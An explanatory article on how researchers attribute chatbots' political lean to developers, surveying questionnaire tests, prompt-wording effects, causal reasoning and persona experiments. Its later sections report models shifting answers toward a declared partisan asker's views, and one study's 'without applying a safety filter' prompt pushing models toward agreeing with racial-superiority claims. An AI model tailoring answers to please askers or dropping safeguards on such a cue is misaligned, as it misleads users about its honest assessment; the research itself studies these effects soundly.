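# Attributing a language model's political slant to its developer: what prompt tests and training experiments can show

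## What it means to say a developer gave a model its politics

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic turn these models into chatbots, which people ask about politics. Between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey question, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Researchers and journalists have responded by testing which way the answers lean. A model's slant is the political lean that a tester measures in its outputs under stated conditions, whatever the cause. To attribute that slant to the developer is to claim that a particular choice by the developer caused it and, in the strong form of the claim, that the developer intended it.

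In everyday speech, people say "they trained this chatbot to be left-wing." More careful versions make the same basic claim. Chatbots have "historically skewed liberal, and sometimes deliberately so", according to *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by Brookings, a Washington research institute. The idea also appears in a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, under which companies that distort outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives" could be deceiving consumers (FTC, 2026).

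### Five steps inside one claim

The everyday sentence packs five separate claims together:

1. The outputs show a slant.
2. The slant holds across a prompt population, which is the declared set of prompts over which the result is meant to hold.
3. The slant differs from a stated comparison, such as a rival's model or an earlier version of the same one.
4. A particular choice by the developer caused that difference.
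5. The developer intended it.

Each step can be true while the next is false. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio under the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, whom to vote for in 479 US races. The prompt demanded one name and forbade hedging, and each model received it three times per race with web search on. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that, among answers naming a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038. Those totals exclude 313 refusals by GPT and 375 by Grok. The results establish the first step for that wording, but not the steps after it.

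The second step is less certain. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. The consumer apps also refused the original question. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people encounter in ChatGPT, because it used the developer interface (the API, through which programmers send text to a model) and a prompt that forces a recommendation. The objection has some force but doesn't invalidate the result. Parikh told reporters that simple prompts got the apps to make recommendations that largely matched the earlier ones (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*).

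The Convovo test compares two models, which agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races. Many attribution claims include no such comparison. A team from Stanford and Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A left-leaning score for one company's model is therefore weak evidence about that company in particular. All eight companies may have made the same choice, or they may all have started from similar text.

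Even a clear difference between two models does not settle step four, because GPT and Grok differ in almost everything that goes into them. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, and that the researchers also found extra instructions in some Grok requests that they could not see at first. Training, search results and hidden instructions could each help explain the difference.

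Finally, a developer can intend a political slant without producing it. The social media company Gab says it built its chatbot Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". But in a Washington Post test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Brookings had earlier given Arya two multiple-choice political quizzes and got conservative answers to almost every question. The tests used different prompts and perhaps different versions of Arya, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, Gab's stated aim would have correctly predicted Arya's answers only in the Brookings quizzes.

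### Where a slant can enter

A political slant can first enter a model through its pretraining text. Developers begin by training a base model to predict text from a corpus drawn mostly from the web. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the main corpus for OLMo 3, one of the three models, 3.84% of sampled documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset examined. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data also correlated with the models' stances, at 0.88. That correlation is strong but covers few issues, and the researchers did not retrain a model on a different mix of documents to see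 whether its stances would change.

Everything a developer does to the base model afterwards is post-training. One part is fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on a chosen dataset, often of example conversations. Ceron and colleagues found about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in a sample of OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples, though the two kinds together made up less than 3% of the sample. Another part uses reward signals. People, or a second model that imitates their judgments, score candidate answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. The raters' politics could influence the chatbot this way. So could the politics of text the raters never saw, because the scoring model usually starts as a language model trained on such text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, argues that scoring models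 do pick up value biases from that earlier training.

A chatbot's slant can also come from its system prompt or from web search, which take effect only when it is running. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Web search brings in whatever the search tool returns. In the Convovo test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. These sources may have made Grok's picks Republican, but conservative sources don't always produce conservative answers. Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of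 outlets, all conservative, and still landed on the left of both quizzes.

User memory is a further route, since ChatGPT can draw on a person's earlier conversations when it answers a new question. The wording of the question can also produce a lean. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a method for finding the responsible words. The researchers had models expand news headlines into articles, used a classifier to label the articles' politics, and altered parts of each headline to see which changes removed the lean. The language of the question matters too. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. The chat model from the French company Mistral disfavoured France when they asked in English and favoured it when they asked in French. The size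 of that swing is uncertain, because in English the model put only about 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

To explain a change in a chatbot's political answers, it is more useful to ask which input changed and who controlled it than to ask, as people often do, whether the prompt or the developer is responsible. When the developer runs the chatbot, the system prompt is also a developer's decision, so a tester who adds or removes it is both varying the prompt and testing a developer choice. If another company runs the chatbot on a rented model, that company chooses the system prompt, and the developer may never have seen it. Control over search and memory is also shared, because the developer builds the tools while publishers and users supply the content.

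### The causal effect of a choice

Step four needs a definition. Take a developer choice C, for example a certain set of fine-tuning examples, and a prompt population. For each prompt *p*, let S(*p*, with C) be the average slant of the model's answers when the developer has made the choice, and S(*p*, without C) the average when the developer has not and everything else is the same. These are averages because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. Then:

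**effect of C = average over all prompts *p* of [ S(*p*, with C) − S(*p*, without C) ]**

The effect of a developer's choice is an average over a population of prompts, so it depends on which prompts that population contains. Suppose a choice moves answers on taxes 0.4 points to the right and answers on immigration 0.4 points to the left. If the population holds equal numbers of each, the effect is zero, although every answer has changed. If three quarters of the prompts concern taxes, the effect is 0.2 points to the right. Two honest testers with different prompt lists could therefore report opposite effects of the same decision. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of variation across issues in a real model, Grok, whose default answers leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

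The second term, S(*p*, without C), is harder to obtain. A developer normally trains and releases one model, so a version that differs only in C either does not exist or is an unreleased file inside the company. Outsiders can observe S(*p*, with C) as often as they like, but they have to use something else in place of S(*p*, without C). A rival's model is a poor substitute, for the reasons the Convovo test shows. An earlier version of the same model is better, but companies change many things between releases.

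The reasoning about Grok in 2025 shows the gap between observing a political shift and identifying its cause. Brookings found that Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test, a 62-item quiz, compared with earlier results. It also cited a New York Times comparison of the May and July versions, in which more than half the answers had moved right. In July, Musk had publicly called one of Grok's answers "idiotic" and promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version answered the same question differently. Brookings judged that fine-tuning was the most likely cause. That may be correct, but Brookings did not test it, and a rewritten system prompt could produce the same change overnight.

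Sometimes researchers can observe both sides of the comparison, as with ChatGPT's memory setting, which any user can turn on or off. Days before the 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, had 160 users send the same political questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models rated the slant of every answer without knowing the setting. The researchers used the repeated answers to measure ordinary variation, which they subtracted. In their preliminary results, turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, a small shift.

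The Princeton team also had to choose its average with care, because Democrats' answers moved one way and Republicans' the other, and a plain average on a left-to-right scale could have come out near zero. The result concerns only memory and doesn't explain why the answers sit where they do with memory off. Convovo's follow-up removed search and added candidates' names at the same time, so the jump in Grok's refusals can't be attributed to either change alone.

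### Three senses of "deliberate"

Even if someone has established the effect, whether it was deliberate depends on what "deliberate" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

In the plainest sense, saying that a developer gave a model its politics means that the developer intended the political result. Gab's description of Arya fits this sense, as do Musk's public statements that he wants Grok closer to his own views. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind a study of chatbots in the 2026 Swedish election, cites those statements in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). A declared aim is good evidence of what the developer intended but, as Arya shows, weak evidence of what the model will output.

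In a second sense, the developer pursued some other aim and the politics came as a side effect. Google's Gemini once produced historically false images of Nazis and of the US Founding Fathers, possibly because of an overcorrection for racial bias in training, as Brookings suggests. People made a decision at every step, but none of them need have intended a partisan result. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the Swedish election study, against reading output patterns as direct evidence of an ideology, because the patterns may result from safety policies, system instructions, training data or post-training decisions.

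In the third sense, the developer knew of a slant and left it in place. This claim depends on what the developer knew and when, so the best evidence would be an internal test result from before a release. Public test results are weaker evidence because a company can dispute them. After the Washington Post published its findings, OpenAI said it had been unable to replicate them, according to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, a repost of the newspaper's article. A case can also move from the second sense to the third when somebody in the company measures a side effect that nobody foresaw and the company ships the next version unchanged.

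The FTC's phrase about ideological objectives seems to require the first sense. But the agency also says Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. If a company adjusted its model to obey that law, its own aim would be compliance, which is the second sense. Fisher, Appel and colleagues write in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that biased training data or raters often shape a model unintentionally and sometimes by design, and that outsiders can never fully discern a decision-maker's true intent. Records of what a developer wrote and did can still make one sense much more likely than another.

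### The disputed zero

Calling a model slanted implies that it departs from some neutral point, but there is no agreement on where that point is. Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral position, because moderate views are also political, and that silence tends to favour the stronger side. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, notes that political orientation tests may have calibration biases too, so a score of zero may reflect how the test's designers balanced its items. In the Brookings study, Grok moved right on the Political Compass Test but came out as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research Center quiz.

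The neutral point for measuring political slant also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues had six models write short texts in Swedish on 107 policy proposals and compared the results with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The models tended to fall near the middle of Swedish politics. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant differences in any model's distances to the parties. American raters, by contrast, judge most chatbots to be liberal. The studies differ in method, model versions and issues, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it would be odd to expect both countries to have the same political centre.

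Stray and colleagues propose defining neutrality by people's approval instead of a zero point chosen by the test-maker. They score each answer by how much people on each side of an issue approve of it. They keep only the answers that could not gain approval from one side without losing it from the other, and call the one with the smallest gap between the two scores neutral. In their survey of 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, answers that gave each side a short paragraph came closest to neutral most often. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal by this measure. The definition is workable and open, since anyone can rerun the survey. But it makes neutrality depend on who is surveyed, and a person who thinks one side is right has no reason to accept it.

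An attribution claim can avoid part of this dispute because it compares two versions of a model, one with the developer's choice and one without it. If a test's zero point is off by *z*, both scores are off by *z*, and subtracting one from the other removes the error. A conservative and a liberal who disagree about which version is neutral can still agree that the second is 0.3 points to the right of the first.

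Subtracting one version's score from another's removes only the errors that both share. Brookings found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused quiz questions far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had. Comparing only the answers they gave would mean comparing different sets of questions, and part of any difference in score would come from that. People can also dispute which issues belong on the scale and which side of each issue counts as left. The difference also doesn't show whether the developer moved the model toward neutrality or away from it, which is usually what the developer's accusers want to know.

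## Political questionnaires under reworded prompts

Most published scores for a chatbot's politics come from questionnaires designed for people. A tester gives the model each item, converts its reply into one of the permitted options, and scores the options with the questionnaire's formula. The tester also has to write some text around each item, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition?", and another tester would word it differently. If the score changes a lot with that wording, it reflects the prompt at least as much as the model, and there is no settled slant to attribute to the developer.

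### From answers to coordinates

The most commonly used questionnaire is the Political Compass Test. Its 62 propositions include "the freer the market, the freer the people", and the four permitted answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two coordinates between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left to the right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The test's owners keep the weights secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues worked them out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). They submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitted a linear formula to most of the resulting scores. The formula predicted the 50 scores they had held back almost perfectly.

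Only 18 propositions count toward the economic score, while 43 count toward the social score and one counts toward neither. Because there are so few economic items, each has a large effect on the score. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social item. A few changed answers can therefore shift a model by several points. The formula also converts answering habits that have nothing to do with politics into political scores. A model that always picked the first option would land more than four points from the centre of the social axis, whatever the propositions were.

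SapplyValues (46 items, three axes) and 8Values (70 items, four axes) work much like the Political Compass but allow neutral answers. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave all three questionnaires to 26 models. The economic scores correlated above 0.9. The Political Compass's social score barely correlated with the SapplyValues score for authority (0.03) but correlated fairly strongly with the one for cultural progressivism (0.72). So a model that scores as "libertarian" on the Political Compass may just be giving culturally progressive answers.

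Testers either let the model write a reply and search it for a permitted option or, if they have access to the model's internal probabilities, average the options' scores, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each answer label next. The second method always yields a score, even for a model that would normally decline to pick a side.

### Forcing an answer

Chatbots often don't give a usable answer when a tester asks for their opinion directly. *More Human than Human*, a widely reported 2023 paper by Fabio Motoki and two colleagues, claimed that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats the vast majority of the time. It recorded no refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, put the same 62 propositions directly to ChatGPT. Running on GPT-4, it declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and answered five directly. On GPT-3.5, it declined 33 and answered 24.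 When they made it choose from a list of options, both versions gave direct answers about 80% of the time.

Part of the explanation was that the paper had mainly tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT didn't use. Its prompt was also very unlike anything a normal user would type. It presented dozens of propositions at once and asked the model to list each proposition with its own choice, an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's. Colin Fraser, whose analysis Narayanan and Kapoor added to their critique, found that when the Republican came before the Democrat, the model's own answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that ChatGPT might well express liberal views to its users but that the paper provided little evidence of it. That seems right, because a finding that reverses when two items in the prompt are swapped is weak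 evidence of the model's politics.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models. Ten had used prompts meant to force a choice, and only three had varied the prompts beyond repeating them. The researchers then gave the test to ten models without forcing a choice. No model gave valid answers to more than 76% of the propositions, and three of the four GPT versions gave none.

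In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the models argued both sides in 63 and refused outright in six. A forced-choice prompt, which makes the model pick one listed option, therefore often replaces a balanced answer with a one-sided one. Compliance also depended on how the prompt forced the choice. When the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job, one GPT-3.5 version complied more often, while the Llama 2 models mostly stopped complying.

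Röttger and colleagues next tested the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, by introducing the propositions in ten nearly identical ways. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. GPT-3.5 moved by a similar distance, and both models' shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. But both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

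Answers also changed when the researchers dropped the answer options and asked for a short piece of writing, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in writing. No proposition showed the reverse change. This suggests that part of the change came from a general tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other, which the scoring formula then counted as a political shift. On the economic axis, it counted about two thirds of the changes as moves to the right. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local rather than global claims", which means describing how a model answers in a particular setting without generalising to its values as a whole.

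### When levels move and differences don't

An attribution claim is about the difference between two versions of a model, so it can still hold when rewording the prompt changes their scores, as long as both scores change in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Researchers often summarise a test of wording with a share of variance, written η² (eta squared). This is the fraction of all the variation in a set of scores that one factor accounts for, such as the model or the prompt. Here is an invented example with two models and three wordings:

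| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −4 | −5 | −3 |
| Model B | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Gap | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average of all six scores is −2.5. The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each score and that average, which is 17.5. Replacing each score with its model's average (−4 for A, −1 for B) and repeating the calculation gives 13.5, so the model's share of the variation is 13.5/17.5, or 77%. Replacing each score with the average for its wording (−2.5, −3.5 or −1.5) instead gives 4, so the wording's share is 4/17.5, or 23%.

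The gap between the two models is 3 points on every wording, because each wording shifts both models' scores by the same amount. The wording share of 23% therefore doesn't affect the comparison between them.

Exchanging model B's last two scores gives it −1, 0 and −2. The models' averages don't change, and the model still accounts for 77% of the variation. The average for every wording is now −2.5, so wording accounts for none of it. But the gap between the models is now 3 points on the first wording, 5 on the second and 1 on the third. The remaining 23% of the variation is the interaction, which is how much the difference between two models changes from prompt to prompt.

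The difference between models can thus be perfectly steady even when the wording share is large, and very unsteady even when that share is zero. A tester should inspect the interaction between model and wording. Measuring it properly takes several runs of each model on each wording, because a single run can't separate the interaction from the ordinary randomness of the model's answers.

### How much newer models move

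Sakhawat and colleagues computed these shares for seven models, using the ten opening sentences from Röttger and colleagues. On the five axes in their main results, the model accounted for between 90% and 98% of the variation and the wording for less than 2%. On the Political Compass's economic axis, the two factors together left less than 3% unexplained. Each model answered once per wording, so this remainder combines randomness with the interaction between model and wording, but it is too small to contain much of either. The result looks weaker on the authority axis of SapplyValues, where the model accounted for 73% of the variation and the wording for 1%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

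These results look very different from the swings of 2024. One reason is that η² depends on which models are in the test. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged +3.0 on the economic axis, while the other six averaged between −2.5 and −6.3. Beside differences that large, almost any effect of wording looks small. But differences between models still account for more than 95% of the variation when η² is recalculated without Grok from the published averages and standard deviations. Each model's scores also varied little across the ten wordings, with a standard deviation between about 0.1 and 0.4 points on either axis. The models were also newer, and only one sentence changed within a long set of fixed instructions.

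The ten opening sentences were also very similar. With them, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged −6.3 on the economic axis, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 across the ten wordings. In another ten runs with no opening sentence, it averaged −5.3. The runs may have differed in other ways, such as their dates, so the missing sentence may not have caused the difference. Still, consistent scores across one set of wordings don't rule out a shift under a slightly different prompt.

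Sakhawat and colleagues chose not to reword the propositions because a rewritten item may no longer measure the same thing. That concern is reasonable, but ordinary users don't ask about politics in a questionnaire's official wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with paraphrased questionnaires. In English, the paraphrases moved the economic scores of four models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, so the gap between the models that moved least and most changed by about 1.6 points. This is an interaction of the kind in the second invented example, and it is large enough to matter for many comparisons between models.

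In the same test, GPT-3.5's economic score shifted by 2.1 points between languages with the official questionnaire, but hardly at all with the paraphrased one. A tester who used only the official version would have wrongly attributed the shift to language. Language does still seem to matter, because other differences between languages remained after the rewording.

### Three hundred ways to give one test

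Debevc and colleagues varied much more of the prompt at once. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They also varied the instructions, the answer labels, the order of the options and the text that introduced the test. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they drew 300 configurations for each model, spread so that every setting appeared many times. They reported the average score across these configurations and how much each factor changed it.

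The language of the prompt was one of the strongest factors, often shifting scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Slovenian could move a score about as much as French, so the size of the shift did not simply depend on how widely a language is used. The researchers interpret these shifts as drift from translation and from how models process different languages, not as evidence that a model holds separate politics for each country. Their design only partly supports this interpretation, because they varied the language of the prompt but not the country it referred to.

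One of the introductory texts told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the test where models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this instruction moved the social score toward the authoritarian end for all 12 model variants, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The models' answers shifted toward agreement with a claim of racial superiority, with the supposed efficiency of one-party states, and with the claim that astrology is accurate. The shift on astrology suggests that the instruction made the models more likely to agree in general, and agreement counts as authoritarian on many of the test's propositions.

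Without any instruction to play a role, the larger models leaned libertarian-left on average, while the smallest scored close to the centre. Debevc and colleagues had arranged the options in four different orders so that random guesses, or a preference for a particular position on the list, would average out to zero. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, chose left-leaning answers to economic items exactly half the time, as random guessing would, while the largest Gemma model did so 71% of the time. The small model's central score therefore reflects a weak signal rather than moderate views.

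This complicates comparisons between a company's older and newer models. If a large new model scores further from the centre than its small predecessor, the company may have changed its politics, or the new model may be better at responding to what the propositions mean. The questionnaire score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but checking the individual answers, as above, helps.

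Many testers remove randomness by making the model always give its most probable answer, a setting known as greedy decoding. Repeated runs then give identical results, which looks like stability. Debevc and colleagues found that for the larger models this setting hides uncertainty without removing it. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, greedy decoding produces "agree" every time. If a small change of wording reverses the split, it produces "disagree" every time, although the probabilities have barely moved. Uncertainty that would have appeared as variation between runs now appears as sensitivity to the prompt. Röttger and colleagues used a deterministic setting of this kind, which may have enlarged some of the swings they reported.

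Less variation between prompts doesn't guarantee that the tester has found a model's "real" position. When Qwen models used their reasoning mode, which generates a chain of intermediate text before the answer, their scores varied less from prompt to prompt but also moved an average of 0.33 points to the left on the economic axis. The reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the two modes ran with different sampling settings.

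The 300 configurations are good at showing how much each factor matters on average, but less good at showing interactions between factors. They cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and Debevc and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify every interaction. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested every combination of model, language and topic, which makes it possible to identify all the interactions among those three factors, and estimated the model's neutral point for each combination. Language on its own accounted for only about 1% of the total variation. But 62% of the systematic variation, which excludes random differences between repeated answers, was related to language. The two percentages have different bases and can't be compared directly, but the first alone would give the impression that language hardly mattered.

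### Changed votes and stable totals

A questionnaire with a few dozen items is too short for many changed answers to average out. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote for or against 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, and compared the votes with those of the parties. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing, green and social democratic parties and least with right-wing ones.

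For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, the researchers also changed the voting instructions. They added detail, replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose", and reversed the order of the options. Smaller models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B changed their vote on a noticeable share of motions, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. Every model's overall pattern of agreement with the parties stayed nearly the same.

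With thousands of motions, changed votes in opposite directions largely cancel out. They wouldn't cancel if a new wording pushed most votes the same way, as the move from multiple choice to free writing did for Röttger and colleagues, so the stable totals are evidence that rewording had no such effect. Other changes to the prompt can still matter. GPT-4o mini hardly reacted to new instructions, but it became less likely to support a motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party. A party's name adds political information, and a model can respond strongly to it even if paraphrasing has little effect.

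Paraphrases usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change a model is reacting to. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, changed only the grammar. They started with 239 policy statements, such as one saying that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate at the door. Four kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, for example by making an active sentence passive or starting it with "It is the vaccination certificate that...". Two kinds reversed it, either with "not" or with an opposite word. Four Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models rated every version 30 times on a seven-point scale of agreement.

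An answer was inconsistent if the model changed sides when the rewrite kept the meaning, or stayed on the same side when the rewrite reversed it. Among the pairs where a model took a clear position on both versions, the rate of inconsistent answers ranged from 3.5% to 27% for the smallest Gemma model and from zero to 14% for the largest Qwen model, depending on the rewrite. Reversals produced the highest rates. The larger models were more consistent, but they also gave neutral or uncertain ratings more often, which removed many of their hardest cases from the count.

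Huang and colleagues also split the variation into three parts. For the smallest Gemma model and the rewrites that kept the meaning, changing the policy issue typically moved the rating by 2.1 to 2.3 points, changing the grammar moved it by 0.6 to 1.2 points, and repeating an identical prompt moved it by about 0.2 to 0.4. Grammar therefore had an effect well beyond chance. The figures for the reversed statements are harder to interpret, because a perfectly consistent model would also change its rating a great deal when a statement turns into its opposite.

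### What a stable score leaves open

A model that keeps scoring on the same side under many wordings has a repeatable disposition, which the second step of an attribution claim requires. The evidence for such a disposition is fairly good in recent models, at least for the average over a whole questionnaire, but weaker for individual answers. It also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles and found that questionnaire scores did not significantly predict the models' mistakes. With only 26 models, they could have missed a modest relationship, but the result does not support treating a questionnaire score as a guide to everything a model does.

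Stability across wordings can also support the third step, that the slant differs from a stated comparison. Grok 4.1 Fast scored more than five points to the economic right of the other six models on average, and rewording the prompts moved each of them by only a fraction of a point, so phrasing is unlikely to explain the difference.

Testing ten wordings still doesn't show why Grok scored differently. All ten went to the same finished model, so any influence from its training or from hidden instructions would affect its answers to all of them. More wordings measure the slant more precisely, but they don't provide a comparison with a version of the model without the developer choice suspected of causing it.

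A developer may still be responsible for a political slant even if the model's score is unstable. It could train the model to favour one side on a few issues, or only when people ask for direct advice, and the effect might disappear when a tester rewords the question or changes the format. A claim that the developer caused the slant would then have to specify the prompts where the slant appears.

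Huang and colleagues copied the internal values that a model computed for an original statement into its processing of the rewritten one. In the middle and later layers, this often restored the original rating. The experiment identifies where in the network an intervention can undo the change in rating, but not which training data or decision made the network respond that way. Finding that cause requires comparing versions of a model whose training differs. Sakhawat and colleagues began to do this by testing two Llama models before and after instruction tuning.

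## Telling the model who is asking or what role to play

The questions in the wording experiments didn't say who was asking. Ordinary users often reveal something about themselves when they mention a job or a church, complain about a politician, or fill in a profile. Companies that build products on a model may also give it a character to play. If such details or roles change the model's political answers, a slant measured with anonymous questions may differ from the one users encounter, and anyone comparing two models has to decide whose questions to use.

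A prompt can describe the asker ("I am a conservative") or give the model a role ("you are a conservative"). When answers move toward the asker's politics, researchers call it sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to what the user seems to believe or want. Moving toward an assigned role is closer to following an instruction. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested environmental attitudes with both forms, using pairs such as "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO", and found that models responded to each. The two effects can be hard to separate, because a model may treat a description of the user as a request for a certain kind of answer.

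### Questions from a declared partisan

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models from five developers the Political Compass Test, a 25-item Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. They could compare each model's answers to the survey questions with those of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents to see which group each answer was closer to. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 most divisive survey questions, changing only what the asker said about themselves. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

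When the asker said nothing about themselves, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. They were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all survey questions and on 70% to 77% of the 500 divisive ones. A habit of agreeing with the test's propositions would not explain the left-leaning scores on the Political Compass, because Törnberg and Schimmel code agreement as right-wing on 36 of them and as left-wing on only 20.

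The main experiment put a single sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." With that sentence added, the models were closer to Democrats on 14% to 43% of divisive questions, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed most. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from left of the midpoint to right of it, while GPT-4o moved about halfway to the midpoint.

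"As a progressive Democrat" had a smaller effect, raising the share to between 85% and 93%. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, every model stayed within five points of its default, so the effect came from the partisan content rather than from merely adding a sentence about the asker.

Törnberg and Schimmel describe the shift to the right for a Republican asker as 8.0 times the shift to the left for a Democratic one. They calculated how much closer the answers came to those of the declared party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.081 for the Republican asker and 0.010 for the Democratic one. All six models showed this asymmetry, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

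The direction of that result is reliable, but the ratio of eight is not, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. When the researchers ran each question three more times and averaged the results, the leftward shift disappeared, so the ratio could not be calculated. The measure can also miss a move to the left, because an answer further left than a typical Democrat's counts as further from Democrats. In percentages of questions, the asymmetry is smaller but still clear, at 28 to 62 points against 10 to 17.

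### What the models assume about an unnamed asker

Törnberg and Schimmel draw a bolder conclusion from these results. They argue that a model answers even an anonymous questionnaire as if the asker wanted left-leaning answers, and that the familiar left lean is partly sycophancy toward this presumed asker. This would also explain the asymmetry, since telling the model that the asker is a progressive would then change little.

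To test the idea, they asked the models which option "the person asking this question wants to hear" on the 30 most divisive questions, before asking for the models' own answers. With no identity given, the models named the option most characteristic of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most characteristic of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time when the asker identified as progressive and 19% of the time when the asker identified as conservative. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker in their own words, and 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

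These answers fit the theory but don't establish it. A model that rates the Democratic option as the best answer might also name it as the one the asker wants, in which case the slant would explain the expectation rather than the reverse. The models also placed the default asker near the centre, at an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

In a smaller experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree who had received one in the post, or a student doing civics homework. If the left lean came mainly from models answering as if a left-leaning researcher were asking, introducing an ordinary American instead should have removed much of it. That introduction moved answers away from Democrats by only 0.035 on average, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. The retiree had about the same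 effect as the ordinary American, and the student had almost none. GPT-5 shifted more, by 0.14 for the ordinary American and 0.64 for the Republican. Sycophancy toward an imagined researcher may therefore contribute to the default slant, probably more in some models than in others, but most of the slant remained when the asker was an ordinary citizen.

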